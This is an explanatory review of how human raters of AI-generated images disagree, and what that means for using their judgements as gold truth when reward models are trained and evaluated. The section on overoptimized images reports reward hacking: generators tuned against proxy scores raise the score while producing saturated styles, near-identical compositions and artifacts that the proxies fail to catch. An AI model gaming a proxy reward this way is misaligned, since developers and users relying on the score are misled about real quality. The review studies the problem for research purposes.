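# Disagreement among human raters of generated images and its limits as gold truth

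## What does "gold" mean when an image generator is trained on a learned reward?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. Developers often train such a model further on a score that imperfectly predicts which images people will like. If this training goes too far, the images get worse while the score keeps rising. To check for this, researchers usually ask people which images they prefer and treat the answers as the "gold" standard, or true quality. But people often disagree about pictures, and it is not obvious what the gold standard is when they do.

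### From prompts to reward models

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, point out that the usual training teaches a model to match the images in its training data, which is a different goal from making images that people find beautiful. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, list common shortcomings of generated images, including wrong numbers of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, and styles that depart from mainstream taste.

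Nobody can write down a formula for a good picture, so developers collect comparisons. In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two images made from the same prompt. Xu and colleagues took prompts written by real users, with four to nine images for each, and hired raters through a data annotation company. The raters scored each image for its match to the prompt, its visual quality and its harmlessness, and then ranked all the images for that prompt. A ranking of nine images contains up to 36 pairs, so 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 comparisons. The raters were third parties, meaning they judged images made from prompts that other people had written.

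The comparisons are the raw material for a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an image and returns a single number. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two images A and B made from the same prompt, it states:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every image's score would not change the probabilities.

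The formula has no term for the rater, so each image gets one score for everybody. Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.85 points. The fitted score is the same whether every rater would pick A seven times out of ten, or seven raters in ten always pick A and the other three always pick B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the underlying mix of preferences when raters differ. Recovering it requires rankings of three or more items.

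Once developers have a reward model, they can optimize against it in two ways. The simpler is selection, or best-of-n sampling, in which they generate n images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, leaving the generator unchanged. Xu and colleagues did this with 64 images per prompt. The other is fine-tuning, which changes the generator's parameters so that high-scoring images become more likely. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced one widely used method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). In DDPO, the generator produces a batch of images, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to high scores. The cycle then repeats. Other methods, including the one Xu and colleagues proposed, directly calculate how a change in each parameter would affect the score.

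### Proxy reward, gold and overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that developers optimize, and gold is the standard they check it against. Overoptimization happens when further optimization raises the proxy reward while quality, measured by the gold standard, falls.

The best-known measurement of this effect concerns language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to trace gold quality over the whole course of optimization, which would have required too many human comparisons. They replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of text responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized a language model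 against each proxy, and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimized model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it can be calculated exactly, as log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a d of about 1.4, the best of 1,000 about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 about 3.2. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed the curve

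R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how steeply gold rises at first and β how quickly the gains erode. The curve is an upside-down parabola. Gold peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the optimized model is no better than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it on values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a related curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

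Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold mainly to optimization producing outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where length helps. They also considered a proxy that equals gold plus random, normally distributed error. Optimizing that proxy still raises gold, but more slowly, because some of the optimization only increases the error. On this simple account, random inconsistency among raters would not be enough to make gold fall.

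The gold labels in this experiment could not conflict, because they all came from one model that would rank the same two responses the same way every time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also fail to match what people intend, and that their setup leaves out this further source of overoptimization.

Later work on language models has mostly kept this arrangement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as gold. In some runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels contradicted the gold model's ordering. All of this disagreement is noise around a single score. They leave a test with human preferences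 to future work.

### What overoptimized images look like

Image generators show a similar pattern. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning in recent image models, reports that human-judged quality typically follows the proxy reward only briefly before it begins to decline.

The damage is often easy to see. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available diffusion model, on a score for aesthetic quality, with animal names as prompts. They compared images from several methods at about the same reward. Images from DDPO and another existing method converged on one saturated style, with similar backgrounds and sunlight. On new prompts such as "four wolves in the park", those two methods also matched the requested colour, number or place less well than the method Zhang and colleagues proposed.

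Generated images can look fine individually and still be too similar to each other. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) shows sets of four images from a method that steers generation towards a high ImageReward score. All four images in a set reach the required score but have nearly the same composition. A rater who saw only one of them could not notice the repetition.

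The faults that appear depend partly on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained one generator on several rewards in turn. Training on HPS, a reward model for human preference, made colours vivid and then over-saturated, and the generator became worse at positioning objects. A reward based on detecting the requested objects led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Under every reward, they also found artifacts, or visible generation errors, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

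### Why people have to decide

To try to detect all this automatically, researchers often score the images with a second reward model not used in training. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* reports that while a generator trained on ImageReward, its score from a separate aesthetic model began to drop on the wolves prompt within 25,000 reward queries.

The second reward model is also a proxy, and it may share the weaknesses of the one it is supposed to check. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which people judged that one image contained artifacts and the other did not. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the aesthetic score did so in only 84. Neither score would reliably detect that a generator was filling its images with artifacts such as extra limbs.

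So people make the decision. Xu and colleagues call human evaluation "the touchstone" and regret only its cost. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, studied overoptimization of images in detail and had three raters make the final comparison between fine-tuned generators. Often the researchers judge the images themselves. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) acknowledges, next to its own sample images, that a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better picture, because optimized images often have too much detail. Zhang and colleagues note that stopping training early to avoid overoptimization also depends on someone looking at the images to decide when to stop.

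Human preferences differ from a mathematics answer key, though. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out about preference data in general, raters judge under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree. In the data of Xu and colleagues, two raters chose the same image in only about 65% of pairs. Calling such judgements gold can mean at least three things.

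### Three readings of human gold

On one reading, the images have a single true ranking, which raters perceive imperfectly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) interprets the Bradley-Terry model this way, with evaluators who do not know the true scores and choose "the correct item" with some probability. Disagreement is then error, and the remedy is more or better raters.

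Much current practice fits this reading, whether or not anyone defends it. Kim and colleagues marked an image as good when at least two of three raters called it good, so that label did not show whether the third rater disagreed. Xu and colleagues had inspectors check every annotation and send invalid ones back for relabelling. They also took their test prompts from the raters who agreed most with the researchers. These procedures make sense when the prompt asks for three dogs and a rater has miscounted, but they can remove a real preference from the data when the rater just dislikes the style.

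A second reading takes gold to be the average preference of a population. If 70% of people prefer A, then A is better by this standard, and the other 30% have a minority taste but need not be mistaken. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, argue that existing reward models capture "average" appeal, and Xu and colleagues themselves describe an aesthetic failure as a departure from "average or mainstream human preference". Adding raters improves the estimate only for the population they come from. Raters from an annotation company and the users of an image generator are different populations and may have different averages. An average also hides spread, because a picture that everyone mildly likes can tie with one that half the raters love and half detest. If majority preferences conflict from one pair to the next, there may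 be no consistent ranking.

Gold can also mean what one particular person wants, most naturally the prompt author. Maerten and colleagues observe that two people who type the same prompt may hope for different pictures, and neither is wrong. A personalized reward model therefore scores an image based on the person as well as the prompt, whereas a consensus reward model gives the image the same score for everyone. Maerten and colleagues trained a personalized model on about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with 15 people rating each image. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes a lighter approach, learning how much weight each user gives to several existing reward scores, and tests this on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated images. However, one person will never supply 100,000 comparisons, so any gold standard for that person rests on little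 data.

The choice between these readings can change which proxy looks trustworthy. Maerten and colleagues tested existing reward models on people whose ratings had not been used to train their own model, counting how often each reward model ordered two images correctly. Against individual people's ratings, ImageReward got 59.8% of pairs right and the aesthetic version of Q-Align, another image scorer, got 59.3%. Against the average rating, ImageReward fell to 57.6% and Q-Align rose to 61.1%. A developer who takes gold to be the average would therefore have a clear reason to choose Q-Align, but one who cares about individual users would have no clear reason to choose either, because ImageReward's half-point lead is too small to rely on.

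## How often do raters agree on which generated image is better?

How often raters agree depends heavily on which images they compare. In the largest published breakdown, agreement ranges from about 62% to 93%, while two people choosing at random between two images would agree 50% of the time. Agreement tends to be near the bottom of that range when the images come from generators of similar quality.

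### The 2023 measurements

The first large measurements date from 2023 and concern generators that are now several generations old. Xu and colleagues found that their hired raters chose the same image in 65.3% of pairs, while the researchers themselves did so in 71.2%. A researcher and a hired rater also agreed 65.3% of the time. The researchers may have agreed more because they shared an idea of what to look for, but the difference is uncertain because the spread was 11.1 points for the researchers and 5.6 for the hired raters.

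Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, published a dataset called HPD v2 with a test set better suited to studying disagreement. For each of 400 prompts, ten raters ranked images from nine generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.0, DALL·E 2 and several older or smaller systems. A hundred of the prompts were captions of real photographs, and for these the raters ranked the photograph along with the generated images. The rankings yielded 153,000 comparisons.

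How often raters agreed varied widely with the pair of generators being compared. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model. They agreed only 61.6% of the time when comparing FuseDream with VQGAN+CLIP, two of the smaller systems. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed less often when the two generators were similar in quality, as measured by the team's own reward model.

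The average agreement in their table, weighted by the number of comparisons, is about 78%, but this figure depends on how many one-sided comparisons the test set includes. Four of the nine generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, CogView2 and DALL·E 2) were closely matched, and raters agreed between 62% and 66% of the time on each of the six pairings among them. That is close to what Xu and colleagues found. Raters agreed only slightly more often, 67.3% of the time, when choosing between a DALL·E 2 image and a real photograph.

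### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages are hard to compare across studies, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how many answers raters can give and how often they use each one. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If raters choose between two options and use each equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of 65.3% gives a kappa of 0.31 and a rate of 93.1% gives 0.86. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups.

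Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing ratings and, on a five-point scale, can treat a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5. For simple choices with plenty of data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical. Neither statistic corrects for how easy the image pairs are, so either can be high because raters compared good images with terrible ones.

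Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, asked three raters which of two images better matched the prompt, and let them answer "unsure". The images came from four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL and Google's Muse, and two sets of prompts. Alpha ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. The raters often disagreed even though they judged only how well the images matched the prompt, a task where personal taste should have mattered less than in a general preference study.

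In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024), three raters judged each pair of image sets, comparing whole grids of eight images as a designer might when looking for ideas. Their agreement, measured only on which grid they preferred or whether they called the two equal, had a kappa between 0.41 and 0.62, depending on the type of prompt.

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement. Language models wrote plans for illustrating a brief, and a single image generator rendered all the plans. The researchers removed images that did not follow their plans, then had three people compare each of 160 remaining pairs. All three gave the same answer for 73.8% of pairs (kappa 0.69), which means that any two raters agreed about 82% of the time.

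This result doesn't show that people agree more about modern image generators. The two images in a pair expressed different ideas, and many of the choices were probably easy. A ranking of the language models based on their text alone predicted the majority's choice in 142 of the 147 pairs where the majority preferred one image.

The table puts the studies on roughly the same scale, assuming 50% chance agreement for the two 2023 datasets.

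| Study | What raters compared | Agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Images made from one user's prompt | 0.31 |
| Wu and colleagues | Nine generators and real photographs | 0.23 to 0.86 |
| Wiles and colleagues | Prompt fidelity, four generators | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Arabzadeh and colleagues | Grids of eight images, three systems | 0.41 to 0.62 |
| Luo and colleagues | Different ideas for the same brief, one generator | 0.69 |

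### The 2025 "convergence" figures

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) report in *HPSv3* that raters' judgements in their dataset, HPDv3, had an average "convergence" of 76.5%, against 59.9% for HPD v2, which looks like a large improvement. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair. The dataset includes images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, along with images from older ones and high-quality photographs.

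The 59.9% cannot be an average of the agreement rates that Wu and colleagues published, since the lowest of those is 61.6%. The supplementary material for *HPSv3* describes convergence as agreement among raters who judge image pairs from the same prompt, but gives no formula. The 59.9% might be corrected for chance agreement, since the 78% average for HPD v2 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56, which is close to 0.599 but does not match it. It might also be the share of pairs that reached some level of agreement.

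The 76.5% average is also puzzling, because Ma and colleagues describe the choices in HPDv3 as meeting a 90% agreement threshold. If at least 90% of raters had chosen the same image in every pair, two random raters would agree at least 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Either the average includes pairs that failed the threshold, or one of the two numbers measures something else.

The dataset's confidence scores don't resolve this question. In one example from the supplementary material, eight of nine raters (89%) gave the same answer, but the pair's confidence score was 0.98. Until someone publishes the formula, the 76.5% should not be compared with Xu and colleagues' 65.3%. At most, it suggests that raters agreed more in HPDv3 than in HPD v2.

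### How accurate could a reward model be?

Disagreement limits how well a consensus reward model can predict individual choices. For one pair of images, let m be the majority share, the fraction of raters who choose the more popular image. A predictor with no information about the rater does best by always picking the more popular image, which is right with probability m. Its best possible accuracy over many pairs is therefore the mean of m.

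The agreement rate, a, does not fix that mean but does restrict it. Two independent raters agree on a pair if they both choose the popular image or both choose the other one:

agreement on one pair = m² + (1 − m)²

Because m is at least one half, 1 − m is at most m, so the expression above is at most m² + m(1 − m) = m. Averaging over all pairs shows that the mean majority share is at least a.

For the upper limit, the same expression can be written as (1 + (2m − 1)²)/2. It follows that the mean of (2m − 1)² is 2a − 1. The mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the mean of 2m − 1 is at most √(2a − 1). Combining the two limits gives:

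a ≤ mean majority share ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

If raters choose independently and there are no ties, the 65.3% agreement rate of Xu and colleagues puts the ceiling between 65.3% and 77.7%. The ceiling is 65.3% if raters are unanimous on 30.6% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 77.7% if they split 77.7% to 22.3% on every pair.

ImageReward, the reward model of Xu and colleagues, predicts 65.1% of the choices in its test set, which is about as often as raters agree with each other. The highest accuracy possible could still be more than 12 points above ImageReward's score, because the rate at which raters agree is only a lower bound on it. It could be higher still on this test set, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from raters who agreed more with the researchers.

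Accuracy on different test sets is hard to compare for the same reason. Ma and colleagues' reward model, HPSv3, scores 85.4% on the HPD v2 test and 66.8% on ImageReward's. If each rater's choice counts separately, the accuracy ceiling for HPD v2 is between 78% and 87%, well above the range for ImageReward. The gap between the two scores could therefore come mostly from the raters and the image pairs rather than the reward model.

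Disagreement among raters doesn't limit a reward model's score on a test against the majority's choice, because the model could in principle match the majority every time. It could get a perfect score even if a large minority of raters disliked the images it favours.

Xu and colleagues report that individual raters matched the majority's choice only 53.9% of the time, although they matched each other 65.3% of the time. By the same reasoning, agreement with the majority should be at least as high as agreement between raters when both are measured on the same pairs without ties. Ties within small groups of raters, or a different selection of pairs, might explain the discrepancy.

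### Choosing raters who agree

Agreement also depends on whom researchers recruit. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Workers rated 100 real photographs and 100 images made by Stable Diffusion for realism and for how well they matched a caption. Each image got three ratings.

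The researchers first admitted any adult with a long record of approved work. Agreement among these workers, measured by alpha, was 0.11 for realism and 0.10 for the match to the caption, barely better than chance. When the researchers also required workers to be in an English-speaking country, alpha rose to 0.39 and 0.26. Workers with "Masters" status, which Amazon gives for good performance, reached 0.53 and 0.44. They also took about twice as long per task as the first group, which suggests that many in the first group were not paying attention.

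Screening changed the results as well as their consistency. The first group rated generated images about one point less realistic than photographs on a five-point scale, while among the Masters the gap was almost two points. Agreement also depended on the wording of the question. Asking whether an image looked like a real photo or an AI-generated one produced an alpha of 0.39, compared with 0.18 for a general question about its quality. None of the 37 earlier papers that Otani and colleagues surveyed had reported how much its raters agreed.

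Removing careless raters is sensible, but screening, such as Xu and colleagues' quality checks, can also remove real preferences. Wu and colleagues had applicants rank 300 groups of images, compared their answers with those of quality checkers, and hired 61% of the applicants. Applicants who often disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well, which gave minority tastes some protection.

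Ma and colleagues set a stricter test. They had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs of images, and each applicant had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. A person guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time. But an attentive applicant who generally agrees with the artists on 65% of pairs would pass only about 12% of the time, and one who agrees on 80% would still fail more than a third of the time.

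People who pass such a test are likely to agree with each other because they all agree with the artists. Some of the high agreement in HPDv3 therefore probably comes from how its raters were recruited. A developer whose intended audience is artists may want this, but it makes the dataset weaker evidence of how much ordinary users agree. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, describe their raters as average people without special training in art.

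### Prompts that divide raters

Raters disagree much more about some prompts than others. Wiles and colleagues looked for prompts on which raters consistently agreed or disagreed about how well the image matched the text, across all four generators and three ways of rating single images. Raters tended to agree on short, concrete prompts such as "five cats", "a green boat" or "a slice of chocolate cake is on a small plate".

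The prompts that divided raters were about three to four times as long on average, with 173 characters against 54 in one set of prompts and 82 against 21 in the other. Many described complicated scenes, asked for written text or named something specific. A rater who has never seen a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cannot easily tell whether an image shows one. Other prompts were open to interpretation, like "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal". However, a prompt counted as "high disagreement" if the variance in its ratings exceeded just 1% of the maximum for every generator and format, so raters may have disagreed only mildly about some of these prompts.

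Prompt length alone probably doesn't explain the differences in agreement. Arabzadeh and colleagues used 500 short photo captions, 500 detailed descriptions of photographs and 500 prompts from users of an image generator. The descriptions averaged 43 words, roughly four times as long as the captions, but raters agreed on them at least as well. The users' prompts averaged 12 words and produced the least agreement. All three raters preferred the same grid, or all called the two equal, for 45.8% of the users' prompts, compared with 68.6% of the detailed descriptions.

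Arabzadeh and colleagues suspect that users' prompts more often ask for a particular mood, quality or style, which would fit both studies. A long, literal description of three cows in a field gives raters many details to check, while "a cozy reading nook in a library" leaves more to their judgement. Raters can still disagree on long prompts when an image gets some details right and others wrong, because they must decide which mistakes matter more.

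Researchers can raise agreement by avoiding difficult prompts, but they then learn less about the requests people actually make. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts into clear sentences with fewer style words, partly because the originals contained contradictions that could confuse raters. One original prompt asked for a Renaissance oil painting that was also "hyperrealist". The rewritten version asked only for a regal depiction of the goddess Isis, so raters no longer had to judge how well an image matched the style the user wanted.

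Raters disagree considerably even on prompts selected for consistent ratings. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts that raters had judged most consistently, average alpha in side-by-side comparisons rose by about 0.03 on one set of prompts and 0.07 on the other. The resulting averages were 0.47 and 0.62.

### Does agreement fall as generators improve?

Raters may agree less often as generators improve. Much of the easy agreement in HPD v2 came from comparing strong generators with weak ones. If all the leading generators can draw a convincing hand and the right number of dogs, raters lose some of the most obvious reasons to prefer one image over another.

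Arabzadeh and colleagues saw signs of this. They noticed that both systems had produced relevant images for prompts on which the three raters all gave different answers. Raters also found it harder to choose between a larger and a smaller version of the same system. On users' prompts, all three raters gave the same verdict on these two versions in 33.9% of cases, compared with 51.7% when either version was paired with a different system.

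However, these results concern the gap between two systems, which can be small whether both are good or both are bad. In HPD v2, raters agreed least when comparing images from two weak generators. Poor images can also make judgements less consistent. When raters scored single images for prompt fidelity on one of Wiles and colleagues' prompt sets, alpha was 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the four generators, and at least 0.64 for the others. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the older generator's lower quality explains its low alpha.

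The newer figures don't show whether agreement is rising or falling. HPDv3 has higher rater convergence than HPD v2 despite its newer generators, but Ma and colleagues also changed the raters, the images and perhaps the statistic. Luo and colleagues compared different ideas drawn by the same generator. A proper test would keep the raters, prompts and question the same and change only the generators. Even then, a lower agreement rate would not show whether raters had different tastes or were choosing almost at random between equally good images.

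## Do raters differ in lasting taste and preferred style, or do they only answer inconsistently?

Adding raters averages out momentary indecision, but when raters have lasting differences in taste, it only gives a more precise average of preferences that still conflict.

Psychologists have tested whether taste is lasting or inconsistent by asking people to judge the same faces, landscapes and paintings twice. Each person's judgements are fairly stable, and for abstract paintings most of the stable part differs from person to person. For generated images, the evidence comes from models that try to predict what a particular person will like. Their predictions improve somewhat when they include information about who is judging, so part of the disagreement is probably lasting taste, but it is unclear how much.

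### The parts of a rating

Suppose several people rate the same images on a seven-point scale. Each rating is the sum of an overall average and four other parts:

rating = overall average + image effect + rater effect + interaction + noise

The image effect is how much more or less people in general like an image than the others, so differences between image effects reflect shared taste. The rater effect is how generous a rater is across all the images. The interaction, which reflects private taste, is how much more or less a rater likes an image than its popularity and the rater's generosity would predict. Noise is whatever would change if the rater judged the image again.

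*Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006), a study of how people judge facial attractiveness, gives an example in which Peter, Paul and Mary get average ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Anne repeatedly gives them 3, 4 and 7, so she has a private liking for Mary's face. Jessica repeatedly gives them 1, 2 and 3. She ranks the faces in the same order as everyone else, and she may like all three less or just use the lower end of the scale.

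If Anne had rated Mary only once, nobody could tell whether the 7 she gave was taste or a slip. With one rating per person per image, the interaction and the noise are mixed together. Recruiting more raters doesn't separate them, but having the same people rate the images again does. Two ratings of an image by the same person share the image effect and the interaction, while ratings by two different people share only the image effect. The gap between how well raters agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other therefore reflects private taste.

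In a pairwise comparison the same person judges both images, so the rater effect cancels out and Jessica would make the same choices as the average rater. The interaction between rater and image doesn't cancel, so private taste affects the choices that developers use to train reward models.

### Faces and abstract paintings

Hönekopp measured the balance between private and shared taste with a "beholder index":

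beholder index = interaction variance / (interaction variance + image variance)

An index of 0 means all stable taste is shared, and 1 means it is all private. Noise doesn't appear in the formula. A second version also counts the rater effect as private taste, assuming that people like Jessica really find the faces less attractive.

In Hönekopp's first experiment, 31 people rated photographs of 77 faces twice, a week apart. On average, the ratings of two different people correlated at about 0.40, and one person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74. The beholder index was 0.49, so private and shared taste were about equally strong. The index can be roughly estimated from the two correlations alone, as 1 − 0.40/0.74 = 0.46.

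Two further experiments gave similar results. The index was 0.56 in one with Asian, Black and white raters and faces, and 0.44 in the other, where 100 students rated 54 faces. The second version of the index was higher each time, between 0.57 and 0.65. Hönekopp found some support for that version in the students' viewing times. Students who gave lower ratings overall also tended to look at the faces for less time, which suggests that they liked the faces less and weren't just using the scale differently.

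*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method to compare faces with abstract art. In this study, 95 women rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings, again twice and a week apart. The table shows results for the half who rated according to their own taste, next to those of Hönekopp's first experiment. The percentages are shares of the total variance in ratings, and small effects of the rating session account for the rest.

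| What people rated | Image (shared taste) | Interaction (private taste) | Rater | Noise | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Hönekopp | 34.0% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 0.49 |
| Faces, Leder and colleagues | 44.7% | 25.7% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 0.36 |
| Abstract paintings, Leder and colleagues | 15.9% | 46.5% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 0.74 |

Raters agreed with each other less about paintings than about faces, and inconsistent answers explain little of that difference. The correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was 0.71 for paintings and 0.80 for faces, while the correlation between different people was about 0.2 for paintings and roughly 0.5 for faces. Most of the disagreement about the paintings therefore came from differences in taste. The women were not art experts, so art training can't explain these differences.

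A week between ratings is, however, a short time for testing whether taste lasts. Some raters may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make private taste look larger than it is. Leder and colleagues gave no margins of error for the indices because they considered the usual methods unreliable for this kind of estimate.

They told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as people in general would. The beholder index for paintings fell only from 0.74 to 0.68, and noise rose from 22.6% to 31.1% of the variance. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings. The women seem to have known which faces other people find attractive but had much less idea which abstract paintings other people like. A developer who tells raters to set their personal taste aside may therefore get noisier ratings that still largely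 reflect that taste.

### Why better images could divide raters more

The beholder index depends heavily on which pictures researchers choose. Hönekopp divided the faces in each experiment into those of middling attractiveness and those at either extreme. The index averaged 0.84 for the middling faces and 0.35 for the extremes. The variance from private taste was almost the same in both sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance from shared taste rose from 0.13 for the middling faces to 1.26 for the extremes.

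This suggests one way agreement could fall as image generators improve. The differences that everyone notices would shrink while private taste stayed as strong as before, so raters would disagree more without becoming less careful. So far this is only a prediction from studies of faces.

A reliable average doesn't show that people share a taste either. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha (a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha), which estimates how closely a panel's average ratings would match those of another panel of the same size. Hönekopp points out that 80 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 on average would still have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. A large panel can therefore produce a very stable ranking of images even if few of its members would rank them that way.

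### Natural scenes and human creations

People also disagree about kinds of art other than abstract painting. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, measured preferences for faces, natural landscapes, the interiors and exteriors of buildings, and artworks. In a review, *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, Chamberlain (2022) puts agreement between viewers at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. These percentages are based on correlations, so 0% means no agreement beyond chance.

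Different people judged each category in that experiment, so Vessel and colleagues ran another in which the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. The participants agreed with each other more about the landscapes, although each person's answers were equally consistent for both categories. Inconsistency therefore doesn't explain why they disagreed more about buildings.

An earlier study by Vessel and Rubin found agreement of 46% for real-world scenes and 20% for abstract images. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* reports their explanation that people have similar associations with familiar scenes but find their own meanings in abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin checked consistency only by comparing the first and second halves of one session, a weaker test than asking again a week later. More recently, *Visual features explain dynamic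 aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* found that models trained on some viewers predicted other viewers' ratings less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animated film made from oil paintings, than for *Home*, the other film tested.

The agreement rate in a study of generated images probably depends on how many of its prompts ask for portraits or landscapes and how many ask for art.

### What the correlations mean for choices between images

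Most studies of generated images report how often raters choose the same image, which is hard to compare with a correlation. If ratings follow a bell curve and the two images come from the set at random, a correlation of ρ between two sets of ratings corresponds to this rate of matching choices:

agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For the abstract paintings in the study by Leder and colleagues, two women would choose the same painting only about 56% of the time, while one woman would repeat her choice a week later about 75% of the time. For faces, two women would agree 66% to 70% of the time, and one woman would repeat her choice about 80% of the time.

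Xu and colleagues found that their raters agreed on 65.3% of pairs of generated images, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. This figure doesn't separate differences in taste from inconsistent answers. If raters would repeat only 65% of their own choices, they have no measurable personal taste and all the disagreement is noise. If they would repeat 80%, personal taste makes up about 43% of their stable preferences. A developer could measure this cheaply by showing each rater some of the same pairs again a week later.

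### Predicting one person's taste in generated images

Maerten and colleagues don't report asking anyone to rate an image twice, so their dataset, PAMELA, can't provide a beholder index. But prediction can also detect private taste. If a model predicts a person's ratings of new images better when it is given that person's identity, then some of the differences between people must be stable, since noise can't be predicted. The improvement probably understates private taste, because the model may have learned only part of it.

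PAMELA suits this purpose because about 200 people rated an average of 365 images each. The set contains 1,977 artistic images and 3,100 that look like photographs, all made with two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, which Maerten and colleagues chose partly to limit artifacts. Raters scored each image on a slider from "bad" to "excellent" and were told to consider both how beautiful it was and how much they liked it.

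The personalized model uses the image, its prompt, the rater's demographic details, and a list of numbers that represents the rater's taste. It learns these numbers in training, so it has none for a new person. Instead, it uses the new person's ratings of 15 images to find the five training raters with the most similar preferences, then blends those raters' numbers.

Maerten and colleagues tested the model on 27 new people. They calculated the rank correlation between each person's predicted and actual ratings, where 1 means a perfect ordering, and averaged the results. The personalized model scored 0.451 and ordered 66.3% of pairs correctly. HPSv3, the best of the consensus reward models, scored 0.402 and ordered 64.3% correctly.

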